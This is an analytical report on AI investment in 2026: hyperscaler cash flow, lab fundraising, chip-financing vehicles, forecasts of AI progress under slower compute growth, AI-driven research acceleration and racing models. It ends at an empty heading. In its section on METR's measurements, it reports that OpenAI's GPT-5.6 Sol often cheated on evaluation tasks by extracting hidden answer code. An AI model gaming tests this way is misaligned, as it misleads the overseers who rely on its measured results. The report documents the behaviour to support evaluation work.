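The parent companies' finances changed abruptly during 2026. In January, analysts expected Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle to spend about $485 billion on capital expenditure that year. By July they expected $730 billion, according to *AI investment boom puts Big Tech's free cash flow under pressure* (Murugaboopathy and Dogra, Reuters, 2026). Analysts then expected annual capital expenditure to rise by $534 billion between 2025 and 2027 and annual operating cash flow to rise by $340 billion, which is $1.57 of extra investment for each extra dollar of cash flow.

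Oracle was the first to spend more on capital expenditure than its operations brought in. In the financial year that ended in May 2026, it spent $55.7 billion and brought in $32 billion, so it had to find about $24 billion elsewhere. Amazon's free cash flow fell to $1.2 billion over the twelve months to the first quarter of 2026, even though its operating cash flow grew by 30%.

Free cash flow turned negative at both Amazon and Alphabet in the second quarter, according to a Morgan Stanley report summarised in *AI“资本局”* (董, 2026). The bank expected Meta's to turn negative a quarter later. It forecast that in 2027 the large cloud companies would spend more than $1.2 trillion in cash on capital expenditure and bring in about $1 trillion from operations.

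By late October, analysts on average expected the five companies' capital expenditure to exceed their operating cash flow in the financial years 2026, 2027 and 2028, according to an S&P Global report covered in 金融界's *5.8万亿美元砸向AI！五大云厂商资本开支将耗尽经营现金流，2028年净债务预测翻倍* (2026). After the companies published their quarterly results, analysts again raised their forecasts for these three years, by $189 billion for capital expenditure but only $102 billion for operating cash flow. They now expect the five to spend $5.8 trillion from 2026 to 2030, half a trillion more than they expected in August.

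The forecast debts are small compared with these sums. Analysts expect the five companies' net debt (what they owe minus the cash they hold) to reach $311 billion in the 2027 financial year and fall to $285 billion the year after. The $311 billion is less than four months of the cash Morgan Stanley forecasts the businesses will bring in, and few lenders would consider that much debt dangerous.

The companies' position is less comfortable than this ratio suggests. Analysts have revised their forecasts in the same direction all year, and they doubled their estimate of net debt for 2028 between August and November. Other forecasters see a wider gap. *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026* (Saxena, 2026) reports that an Arete Research analyst told a conference in September that four of the companies would spend $600 billion more than their businesses generate through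 2028. Arete's total for capital expenditure, $1.8 trillion, is hard to reconcile with Morgan Stanley's $1.2 trillion for 2027 alone, so the two firms must be counting different things. Net debt also leaves out most of the companies' commitments to landlords and suppliers.

### How much outside capital is there?

*Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* (Heninger, 2025) tried to estimate when investors would run out of money for the labs. It added up the announced funding rounds of three labs, fitted a constant growth rate to each lab's total, and compared the extrapolated totals with the pools of money that investors manage.

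By September 2025 OpenAI had raised about $62 billion, Anthropic $30 billion and xAI $22 billion. These totals were growing 2.2-fold, 3.5-fold and 3.3-fold a year. Heninger extrapolated this growth to see whether it could last, though he called the extrapolation reckless. If the trend continued, the three companies would have raised $780 billion by July 2027, over 60% of the $1.2 trillion that US venture capital funds then managed. By July 2030 they would have raised $23 trillion, more than all the world's sovereign wealth funds held and well over a third of the value of either the US bond market or the US stock market. By July 2033 they would have raised more than the world's total wealth of about $500 trillion. Heninger left open what would happen when the trend ended.

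Fourteen months later, fundraising was at or above his trend. OpenAI's $122 billion round in 2026 brought its total to about $184 billion, if investors pay the conditional parts, compared with the trend's $177 billion for the start of December. Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October, compared with about $116 billion on the trend, and Landymore reports that its November listing raised another $81 billion. Some of that sum may have gone to earlier investors, because Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) covers both new shares and shares sold by existing holders. If all of it went to the company, Anthropic had reached a total that the trend doesn't give until spring 2027. xAI is now part of SpaceX, so its series can't be continued.

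The two labs raised up to $314 billion after Heninger published his figures, equal to about a quarter of the US venture capital pool. Much of the money came from outside the pool, so they did not exhaust it. Anthropic's listing gave it access to the stock market, where $81 billion is just over a thousandth of the total value.

Heninger also assumed that labs spend most of what they raise. He needed this assumption to use funding as a measure of what AI development costs, but it has turned out to be wrong for Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised by October, so it could keep spending for some time if fundraising stopped.

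His conclusion has proved more accurate. He wrote that either labs would earn more than they projected or the growth in capital could not go on much longer. Anthropic has earned more than it projected. Its projections for 2027 revenue were $12 billion in the base case and $34.5 billion in the optimistic case, and it took in $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

The trend must still break, probably before 2030. Suppose investors would put at most 5% of the US stock market's 2025 value, or $3.1 trillion, into one lab. If Anthropic has raised $222 billion and the total keeps growing 3.5-fold a year, the total would reach that limit around the end of 2028. That is more than the whole company was worth in early December, about $2.2 trillion. The 5% share is arbitrary, but at this growth rate a larger one would hardly delay the date.

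Investors can also refuse one lab while they fund another. OpenAI struggled to complete its $20 billion round after lowering both the amount and the valuation, within weeks of other investors paying $81 billion for Anthropic's shares. Capital for AI was still available, but OpenAI was close to the limit of what investors would provide on its terms. It might raise that limit by accepting a lower price or by going public, which it plans to do in 2027.

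### How companies have moved the ceiling

At first, the large technology companies could easily find extra money by keeping cash they had been returning to shareholders. Alphabet used to spend more than $60 billion a year buying back its own shares. It cut this to zero and sold $50 billion of new shares in the second quarter of 2026, according to 董. Together, the two steps made more than $110 billion available. Alphabet never has to repay this money, but its existing shareholders now own a smaller part of the company, and it can cancel the buybacks only once.

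The large cloud companies then turned to borrowing. They accounted for 2% of the bonds issued by creditworthy US companies outside the financial sector in 2025, and for 19% in 2026 up to early September. The debts and leases on their balance sheets had reached $770 billion. Lenders charge some of them more than others. Oracle's ten-year bonds were yielding 6.9% and its thirty-year bonds 7.9%, so any new data centre it finances this way has to earn more than that.

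Leases let a company use a data centre that somebody else has paid for. The owner is often a special-purpose vehicle, a company that exists only to hold the building. The cloud company promises to rent the finished building, and lenders fund construction because they trust the tenant. The cloud company records the promise as a debt only when the lease begins. By September, companies had signed leases worth $1.1 trillion that had not yet begun, including $329 billion at Microsoft, $279 billion at Meta and $261 billion at Oracle. The cloud companies, Nvidia and the chip designer Broadcom had made a further $1.7 trillion in purchase commitments, including $707 billion by Alphabet.

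Some customers pay in advance. Oracle received $4.6 billion from customers in its latest quarter to spend on equipment for them. Because Oracle will deliver the service more than a year later, it has to record interest on this money at its normal borrowing rate, so the prepayment works much like a loan.

An accounting change can make a company look further from its spending ceiling without giving it any more money. Microsoft recently lengthened the assumed life of its data centres from 15 to 25 years. Under the accounting rules, this moved many of its leases out of the category it counts as capital expenditure. Its reported free cash flow goes up, but it owes the same rent. Free cash flow is therefore a poor way to compare how close two companies are to their ceilings unless both account for their leases in the same way.

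### Who loses if a lab stops paying?

Labs have no credit rating, so they would normally pay much more to borrow than Broadcom or Nvidia does. Both chip companies have announced financing vehicles that let a lab borrow on the strength of the chip company's credit. Broadcom's vehicle could finance up to 20 gigawatts of computing. In Anthropic's filing, Broadcom is the largest potential source of infrastructure financing, at $42 billion, followed by Google at $20 billion and Amazon at $15 billion.

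A special-purpose vehicle sells bonds to investors and uses the proceeds to buy chips from Broadcom, which is paid at once. The vehicle leases the chips to the lab, whose rent pays the interest and gradually repays the bonds. If the lab defaults and the vehicle cannot resell the chips for enough to repay the bondholders, Broadcom makes up the difference under a residual-value guarantee.

*Anthropic's S-1*, Augment's June 2026 attempt to reconstruct what Anthropic would have to disclose, gives the reported terms of one such deal. The vehicle would issue $6 billion of A1 notes, $25 billion of A2 notes and $4.5 billion of B notes, with Broadcom supporting the senior notes, which are repaid first. At the time, nobody had publicly confirmed that the deal had closed.

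Suppose Anthropic defaults after its rent has paid off the A1 notes. The vehicle would still owe $25 billion on the A2 notes, which Broadcom guarantees, and $4.5 billion on the B notes, without a Broadcom guarantee. Who bears the loss would then depend on the price of used chips. The amounts below are illustrative and leave out interest and legal costs.

| The chips sell for | Broadcom pays | Holders of B notes lose | Holders of A2 notes lose |
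|---|---|---|---|
| $30 billion | nothing | nothing | nothing |
| $27 billion | nothing | $2.5 billion | nothing |
| $15 billion | $10 billion | $4.5 billion | nothing |
| $5 billion | $20 billion | $4.5 billion | nothing |

Holders of the A2 notes lose money only if Broadcom cannot pay, so they accept a low interest rate, and the lab gets its chips cheaply as a result. Broadcom takes the largest risk in exchange for a sale it might not otherwise have made.

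The guarantee works well if one lab fails and its rivals want the chips, but it works badly if demand for AI falls everywhere, because several labs would return their chips at once and the resale price would collapse. Broadcom would then owe money on many guarantees while selling few new chips. Such guarantees raise each lab's spending ceiling, but they also make it depend on the other labs' ceilings and on their suppliers' finances.

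The cloud companies carry a similar risk without any special vehicle. S&P Global reports that Alphabet, Microsoft, Oracle and Amazon have signed contracts to provide $2.5 trillion of future services, 40% of it ($998 billion) to OpenAI and Anthropic. Three of these four companies have also invested in Anthropic. So part of the revenue meant to justify their data centres depends on labs they help fund.

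### Will cloud revenue cover the bill?

Optimists can point to fast-growing sales. Microsoft's AI business had passed $37 billion of annualised revenue by July 2026, and Amazon's cloud unit grew by 28% in the first quarter. S&P Global notes that operating cash flow has paid for most of this boom so far, whereas borrowing paid for much of the internet boom of the 1990s. On the optimists' view, free cash flow is negative because companies pay for data centres before earning anything from them, and it will recover as more customers use them. Analysts' forecast of a small decline in net debt in 2028 fits this view.

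The case for caution is that revenue still has to grow a lot. Microsoft's $37 billion was a year's worth of AI sales, but the company spent $37.5 billion on capital expenditure, including leases, in one quarter around the end of 2025. Data centres last for years, so sales need not match spending in the same year, but chips lose much of their value within a few years.

As a rough test, if OpenAI and Anthropic spread their $998 billion of contracted cloud payments evenly over ten years, they would owe about $100 billion a year. Their combined revenue in late 2026 was running at about $117 billion a year, which would leave about $17 billion for salaries, their other chips and everything else. That is too little, but they could probably manage if their revenue doubled. A shorter payment schedule would require more growth.

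Such growth was easy to imagine in mid-2026, when Anthropic's quarterly revenue had just risen by almost 150%. The next quarter it rose by 45%, and OpenAI's annualised revenue stopped rising. At 45% a quarter, Anthropic's revenue would still more than quadruple in a year. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown partly to better models from rivals and expects growth to pick up again. The slowdown shows how quickly the forecasts behind these contracts can go wrong, though one weak quarter at each lab doesn't show that demand is running out.

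The evidence supports the optimists' view that the parent companies can pay, and the sceptics' doubts that they will want to. Alphabet or Microsoft could borrow several hundred billion dollars more without straining its business, but shareholders may object before it borrows that much. In the year to July 2026, all five companies except Alphabet did worse on the stock market than the average large US company, and Oracle's shares had lost 36% since January. Only Oracle looks close to the most it *can* spend.

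### How much of this money pays for frontier training?

Analysts expected the five companies to invest $730 billion in 2026, but that figure covers all their capital expenditure because they do not consistently report what they spend on AI. The labs' compute bills are a better guide to AI spending. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, and Anthropic's bill should reach around $30 billion, based on its first nine months. The total of about $80 billion is a ninth of the five companies' capital expenditure, though the comparison is loose because the labs' bills are rent and the companies' spending is the purchase price of equipment.

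Only part of the $80 billion goes to R&D. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on computing for its customers, according to Kahn, which leaves about 73% of its compute bill for R&D and other internal uses. If both labs spend 70% of their compute bills on R&D, that comes to about $56 billion. If a tenth of that pays for final training runs, as at OpenAI in 2024, those runs cost less than $6 billion, or under 1% of the five companies' capital expenditure. Training at Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI would add to this, but even three times as much would be a small part of that expenditure. Final runs account for a somewhat larger share of the computation than of the cost, because experiments leave chips idle more often, as Epoch AI points out.

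Training runs could therefore keep growing for a time after a halt in data-centre spending, because the chips already installed could support much larger runs if their owners gave up other uses. Whether they would depends on what those uses earn. SpaceX, which owns both xAI and some of the largest AI data centres, has chosen to rent part of its capacity to Anthropic and Google, two of xAI's rivals.

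## What would slower spending growth do to AI progress, and what would labs do instead?

A lab whose budget stops growing still gets more compute each year, because chips get cheaper. But at the recent 49% yearly gain in price-performance, its compute would grow only 1.5-fold a year, whereas the compute used in the largest training runs has grown fivefold a year since 2020. How much this would slow AI progress depends on how labs find better algorithms. If they find them mainly by running experiments, a shortage of compute would mean both less training for models and fewer discoveries about how to train them well. If they find them mainly by thinking, they could keep improving their models on a flat budget, especially once AI does some of the thinking.

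### From compute to longer tasks

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out how a compute slowdown would affect AI progress if that progress depends on experiments. They measure progress by time horizon, a metric from the nonprofit METR. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a human expert needs. The horizon reflects task difficulty rather than the model's working time, since models usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do.

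Let C be training compute, E the compute used for experiments and A the efficiency of the algorithms, so that doubling A does as much good as doubling C. If the time horizon follows a power law in A × C with exponent γ, then

growth of horizon = γ × (growth of C + growth of A)

The growth of A comes from a standard economic model of research, in which more experiments bring faster progress but each improvement makes the next one harder to find:

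growth of A = constant × E^λ / A^β

This rate can stay steady only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast, which means that A grows at λ/β times the rate of E. If training and experiments also keep constant shares of R&D compute, both grow at the same rate as the total, and

growth of horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of R&D compute

Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.45 and take λ/β to be about 0.95, so the time horizon grows at about 0.89 times the growth rate of compute. Both rates are logarithmic, so fourfold growth is twice the rate of twofold growth. If compute grew only 1.5-fold a year, the time horizon would double about every two years, compared with every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

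They calibrated the forecast on OpenAI, reconstructing its R&D compute for 2018 to 2025 from its tax filings and Epoch AI's estimates. Compute and time horizon both rose along nearly straight lines on a logarithmic scale. That alone is weak evidence that the two are linked, because any two quantities that grow steadily will look proportional.

A better test used two families of open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models in a family share their algorithms and differ mainly in compute, so under a power law both families should follow straight lines with the same slope. A single slope fitted the 30 data points well, with an R² of 0.906 (1 is a perfect fit). The line flattened at the top, possibly because Meta trained its largest Llama on the same text as its smallest, which left the large model short of data. Correcting for such imbalances raised the R² to 0.949.

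Whitfill and colleagues do not consider this test decisive, and it covers only half of their argument. It compares models with the same algorithms, so it cannot show whether algorithms improve because of experiments.

The forecast uses OpenAI's own projections of its compute spending, which imply growth near the old rate until about 2028 and slower growth afterwards. AI would then complete one-month tasks at 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 under the old trend. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Delays are greater for longer tasks and higher reliability because more of the doublings they require come after the slowdown begins. A version with diminishing returns to compute fitted the two families slightly better and lengthened the delay for one-week tasks from two years to seven.

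### The missing researchers

Whitfill and colleagues include experiments in their formula for algorithmic progress but leave out researchers, which assumes that research labour is not the constraint. They acknowledge that this rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems that do research keep accelerating AI progress without additional chips, so their forecast would fail if one began.

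In a version of the model that includes human researchers, labour has a weight of two-thirds in research and OpenAI's staff grows 1.6-fold a year. Halving compute growth then cuts the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. The difference is small despite labour's larger weight because headcount grows slowly, a limit that AI capable of doing research would remove.

By the same figures, if compute growth slowed from fourfold to twofold a year, the effective amount of research labour would have to grow almost sevenfold a year to keep the time horizon growing at its old pace. Labs could not hire researchers that fast, but they could add AI labour by running more copies of a model and replacing each model with a better one.

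### METR's measurements in 2026

Progress has been much faster than the forecast. METR (2026) revised its estimates in January and still found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but the doubling time was 131 days for models since 2023 and only 89 days for models since 2024. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) wrote that the 2019–2025 trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours at the end of 2026. When she wrote in March, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours.

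METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), appeared in November and used much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could by then finish tasks that take people about a working week, and that this horizon was doubling every 3.6 months. A working month is about two doublings away, so at that pace AI would reach it in mid-2027, well before the 2029 date in the forecast that assumes no slowdown.

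Measurements at this length are unreliable. The Decoder notes that only five of the 228 tasks in METR's earlier set were designed to take 16 hours or more. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. Its time horizon was 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those attempts, and over 270 hours if it accepted them. METR considered none of these numbers robust. The speed of the trend is more certain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for errors in the human completion times and found that they could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

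Compute spending has not slowed, so none of this refutes the prediction of a slowdown, but it does weaken the claim of proportionality. A doubling every 3.6 months is tenfold growth a year, and the formula requires compute to grow about thirteenfold to produce that. OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute bills grew three- to fourfold, enough to buy perhaps four to six times as much computing.

So something besides the amount of compute has contributed. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error on tasks with checkable answers, may be one cause. It has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). If moving compute into reinforcement learning gave labs a burst of progress, growth should fall back once that shift is complete, but it could stay high if AI has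 begun to speed up research.

### Longer waits for hardware

Compute growth could slow even while investors remain willing to pay. Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI argued in 2025 that returns are too uncertain for anyone to fund a thousandfold increase at once. Investors prefer to pay for perhaps a tenfold increase, see how the resulting product sells, and then decide whether to fund the next increase. Each round takes longer than the last because larger amounts of compute take longer to obtain.

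| What the lab needs | Investment in compute | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about half a year |
| A data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade of a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

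Edelman and Ho conclude that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the wait. When they wrote, OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute, and that amount was growing 2.2-fold a year, which would have led to a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Because the delays accumulate from one round to the next, they instead expect the cluster around 2035. The one-year estimate is uncertain, since elsewhere in the article they give eight months per tenfold increase and acknowledge that the true figure might be four months.

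Spending has accelerated since then, and Anthropic shortened its wait by renting computing capacity from SpaceX. Builders can also beat the usual schedule, as xAI did when it finished its first Colossus cluster in 122 days. But a lab can rent only what someone has already built, and the longest waits in the table begin at a scale that neither lab has reached. The argument remains plausible for the late 2020s, but the predicted early slowdown has not happened so far.

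### Why labs will not simply train for longer

A lab with a fixed number of chips could put more compute into each run by training for longer. Labs have lengthened frontier runs by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, and longer runs have provided about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, according to Epoch AI. This can't continue, because to finish by the same date, a longer run must start earlier, with older chips and algorithms.

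If a lab wants to finish a training run on a given date, and chips and algorithms together improve at a rate g, the effective compute of a run lasting T years is proportional to T × e^(−gT). This is largest when T = 1/g. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year and chips 1.35-fold, so g is about 1.4 and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Its range is about 6 to 14 months. On current trends, frontier runs will reach this length around May 2027, though the date could be anywhere from August 2025 to September 2029.

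After that, labs could keep training compute growing fivefold a year only by adding chips faster or by spreading a run over several clusters. Otherwise, growth would drop to about 3.6-fold a year.

This limit on the length of a training run depends on how fast algorithms improve. If they improved at half their present rate, the best length would rise to about 14 months, so labs in a general slowdown could recover some of the loss by training for longer. If AI researchers doubled the rate, the best length would fall to less than five months.

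### A larger share for the final run

Edelman and Ho expect that labs could keep training compute growing fivefold a year for another year or two after growth in their total compute slows, by taking compute from other uses. In 2024, final training runs used a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute. Raising that share to half would be a one-time change that made the runs five times larger, roughly one year's growth at the recent rate.

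The leading labs show little sign of having begun to shift compute toward final training runs, since GPT-5 had a smaller final run than GPT-4.5. The smaller Chinese labs MiniMax and Z.ai gave final runs a larger share of their compute than OpenAI did. This may hint at the effect of tighter budgets, but two companies are too few to establish a pattern.

Larger training runs leave less compute for experiments. If OpenAI raised the share of its compute that goes to training from a tenth to a half, it would have 44% less for experiments. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, its algorithms would eventually be 57% as good as they would otherwise have been, so the fivefold larger run would yield only 2.9 times the effective compute. The model also implies that the best share for training is about half. Labs have chosen far less, so either they are badly misallocating billions of dollars or they learn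 more from experiments than the model assumes. If they do learn more, cutting experiments would slow their algorithmic progress more than this calculation suggests.

### Smaller models and copies of large ones

A lab can also train a smaller model on more data, which makes training less efficient but saves money every time someone uses the model. The tradeoff can be estimated from the loss formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted, with both exponents set to 0.3. Compared with the model that reaches a given loss with the least training compute, a model half as large needs 2.4 times the data and only 20% more compute to reach the same loss. A model a quarter as large needs 11 times the data and 2.8 times the compute. At an eighth of the size, training takes about a hundred times the compute, and below a tenth, no amount of data is enough.

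Halving a model's size is therefore well worth the cost for any lab with many customers. Halving the cost of each answer would have saved Anthropic more than a billion dollars in the first half of 2026. Frontier labs no longer publish their models' sizes, but Alibaba does for its open-weight models. Between Qwen 2.5 in 2024 and Qwen3 in 2025, Alibaba doubled its training text to about 36 trillion tokens (fragments of words). It reported that a new base model with 32 billion parameters matched an old one with 72 billion. Better data and methods presumably also helped.

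Labs can also make a smaller model by distillation, training it to imitate a large model's answers. In January 2025 the Chinese lab DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, most of them produced with its large R1 model, to train six smaller models with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. For a 32-billion-parameter model, distillation worked better than training the small model directly with the reinforcement learning that had produced R1's abilities.

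Distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one, can make frontier abilities cheap to serve. But someone must first pay for the larger model, and there is little reason to expect imitation alone to produce a copy that surpasses it. Distillation also lets followers catch up with leaders at low cost, which weakens a lab's reason to pay for the next large model.

### More computing for each answer

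A model can make up for some missing training by reasoning for longer on each task, or by trying several solutions and keeping the best. Estimates collected in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* imply that ten times the training compute raises a model by about 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. They also imply that each point has roughly the same effect as a 16–35% increase in inference compute, the compute a model uses for its work. A lab that forgoes a tenfold larger training run would therefore need between 9 and 90 times as much inference compute to get the same work done. This wide range comes from studies of older models.

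Labs have nevertheless moved in this direction for their own research. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. That share must have started below 1%, so the increase is less dramatic than it sounds, but coding inference could now use a considerable part of OpenAI's research compute.

The drawback is that a lab pays for training once but pays for inference on every task. Using ninety times as much inference may be worth the cost for a valuable research problem, especially if a computer can check which attempt succeeded. But few customers would pay ninety times as much for help with ordinary office work, and if the lab covers the cost, it reaches its economic ceiling sooner.

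### AI that does the research

Automated research could change the outlook most, because it undermines the assumption behind the 2033 forecast. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) tested its effect directly in a small randomised pilot, in which people used one of two Anthropic models to make a training script run faster. Those with the newer Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of their own working time to match what users of Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The task had a clear measure of success, which suits AI.

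The broadest evidence comes from inside Anthropic, where METR staff spent eleven weeks from August to October 2026. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up were closer to 1.3-fold or 3-fold. On the benchmark index METR could publish, the acceleration falls from 1.9-fold to 1.4-fold when models from all developers are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers can't check it.

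Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger gain in researchers' productivity. Part of a model's improvement comes from compute, and AI had not increased the supply of compute, so algorithms must have improved two to three times as fast to double the total. Finding better algorithms requires both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, doubling labour multiplies output by only the square root of two, so labour must have become four to nine times as productive. Cotra settles on roughly tenfold, because the easiest ideas run out sooner when research goes faster. Anthropic's staff informally put their own gain at about twelvefold.

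In April 2026 Anthropic's staff had reported a fourfold gain. A tripling in about seven months is close to the nearly sevenfold yearly growth that would offset a halving of compute growth. So AI might currently be adding about as much research labour as a lab would need to keep up its pace through such a slowdown. But that growth would have to be repeated every year, and people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

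*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calculates that for progress to keep accelerating with no growth in staff or compute, each additional point on the Epoch index must raise research productivity by at least 15%. A fourfold gain over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8 is 9% per point, which is too little, while a twelvefold gain would be 17%, just enough. But if labour makes up only half of research effort, as Cotra assumes, a twelvefold gain in labour raises total effort 3.5-fold, or 8% per point. Newer models score higher still, and spreading the same gains over more points would lower these figures. However, the figures are averages, and the most recent points have probably helped research more than the early ones.

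The effect of slower spending growth on AI progress depends on how well labour can replace experiments. An attempt to estimate this from the labs' past choices was inconclusive. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR observed no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns at Anthropic. But Anthropic's compute was growing fourfold a year at the time, so a compute bottleneck would have been hard to see.

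Better algorithms may also need larger training runs to be useful. In one set of estimates in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, algorithmic efficiency improves 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. In the extreme case, an improvement is useless until a lab has enough compute to exploit it, so a lab with flat compute would stagnate however many ideas its AI produced. Alternatively, researchers may have found methods for large scale because labs were scaling up, and would look for different ones if compute stopped growing.

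Models' poor judgment is another limit. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. People may therefore still have to choose which experiments to run, and each poor choice wastes a larger share of a lab's compute when compute is scarce.

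## Does the race between labs ease or intensify near a spending ceiling?

Near a spending ceiling, a lab may ease off because the next step costs too much, or race harder because no lab can pull ahead any more. Formal models of such contests support both outcomes, depending on the kind of ceiling. A single low ceiling for all labs makes rivals more evenly matched, which can raise their total spending and make them less careful. When ceilings differ, the poorer labs tend to give up. In 2026 the large technology companies raised their spending plans even as their cash ran short, although customer demand explains much of the increase.

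### Why a small lead is dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety precautions s, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). The team with the highest c − s wins, so a less capable team can still win by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it and 1 − e to the others, where e is "enmity", or how much a team minds losing to a rival. After a disaster everyone gets 0.

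If the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ, the second team can win only by cutting its precautions to just below s − Δ, where s is the leader's level of precautions. Its AI would then work with only that probability. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s(1 − e). The second team has no reason to undercut the leader as long as s is at most Δ/e, so the leader sets its precautions at Δ/e. With e at its maximum of 1, the chance of disaster rises from 70% to 90% as the lead shrinks from 0.3 to 0.1.

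A shared ceiling could shrink the leader's advantage by making labs' budgets more alike. Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and μ, so a smaller μ means more evenly matched teams. For two teams with e = 1, their formula gives a disaster risk of 42% when μ is 2 and 67% when μ is 1. Adding teams also raises the risk, which is 67% for five teams when μ is 2. If a ceiling drove three of five labs out of the race and halved μ from 2 to 1 for the other two, the risk would therefore stay at about 67%.

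The risk also depends on whether the teams know their own and each other's capabilities. For two teams with μ = 1, it is 67% if they know both and 50% if they know neither. AI labs are closer to the full-information case because anyone can test a rival's released models, though not its unreleased ones.

The model differs too much from the AI industry for these percentages to serve as forecasts. It assumes a single race with one winner, whereas labs release new AI models every few months and the second-placed lab can still earn billions. It also sets each team's capability by luck, not by spending. A ceiling limits only what labs can buy, so a lab with better researchers or algorithms could keep its lead when budgets become equal. The prediction that a smaller lead leaves less room for caution does not depend on these details, as long as labs mind losing and can go faster by skimping on safety.

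### How a cap can raise total spending

Armstrong and colleagues leave money out. In *Caps on Political Lobbying*, Che and Gale (1998) studied how much two lobbyists spend when each has a fixed limit and a political favour goes to whoever spends more. Neither gets any money back, so economists call this an all-pay auction. Che and Gale note that it also describes research contests. It fits AI training in that a lab cannot recover the cost of a model that comes second.

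Suppose winning is worth 200 to one lab and 100 to another, perhaps because the first has more customers. The weaker lab will never spend more than 100, so the stronger lab could be sure of winning by spending slightly more than that. But if the weaker lab expected this, it would spend nothing, and the stronger lab would have wasted its money. The only stable outcome is for both labs to vary their spending unpredictably. The weaker lab spends nothing half the time and 25 on average overall. The stronger lab spends 50 on average and wins three times in four. Expected total spending is 75.

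Now suppose neither lab can spend more than 49. The weaker lab can then match whatever its rival spends. An even chance of winning 100 is worth 50, so spending 49 leaves it slightly better off. The stronger lab cannot outbid it and also spends 49. Total spending rises to 98. The stronger lab's expected profit falls from 100 to 51, while the weaker lab's rises from 0 to 1.

With two labs, a cap raises expected spending only if it falls within a narrow range. In the example, caps between 50 and 100 leave expected spending at 75, caps between 37.5 and 50 raise it, and lower caps reduce it. A tighter cap can raise spending again if it attracts another lab. Suppose winning is worth 90 to a third lab. It stays out when the cap is 49, because a one-in-three chance of winning 90 is worth only 30. At a cap of 29 it joins, and the three labs together spend 87.

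Che and Gale assumed that both rivals have the same limit. Labs usually don't, so the last two rows of the table apply the same method to cases where only one lab has a limit. In those rows, ties are assumed to go to the lab without a limit, since it can always spend a little more.

| Limit on spending | Stronger lab spends | Weaker lab spends | Total | Stronger lab wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 25 | 75 | 75% |
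| 70 for both | 50 | 25 | 75 | 75% |
| 49 for both | 49 | 49 | 98 | 50% |
| 20 for both | 20 | 20 | 40 | 50% |
| 49 for the weaker lab only | 37 | 6 | 43 | 94% |
| 49 for the stronger lab only | 12 | 43 | 55 | 6% |

When only one lab has a limit, its rival can be sure of winning by spending slightly more than that limit. The limited lab therefore usually stays out, and the race becomes much cheaper. This holds even if the limited lab has twice as much to gain from winning. A standalone lab competing with a lab that has a rich parent resembles the last two rows more than the row where both labs stop at 49.

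### Ceilings that bend

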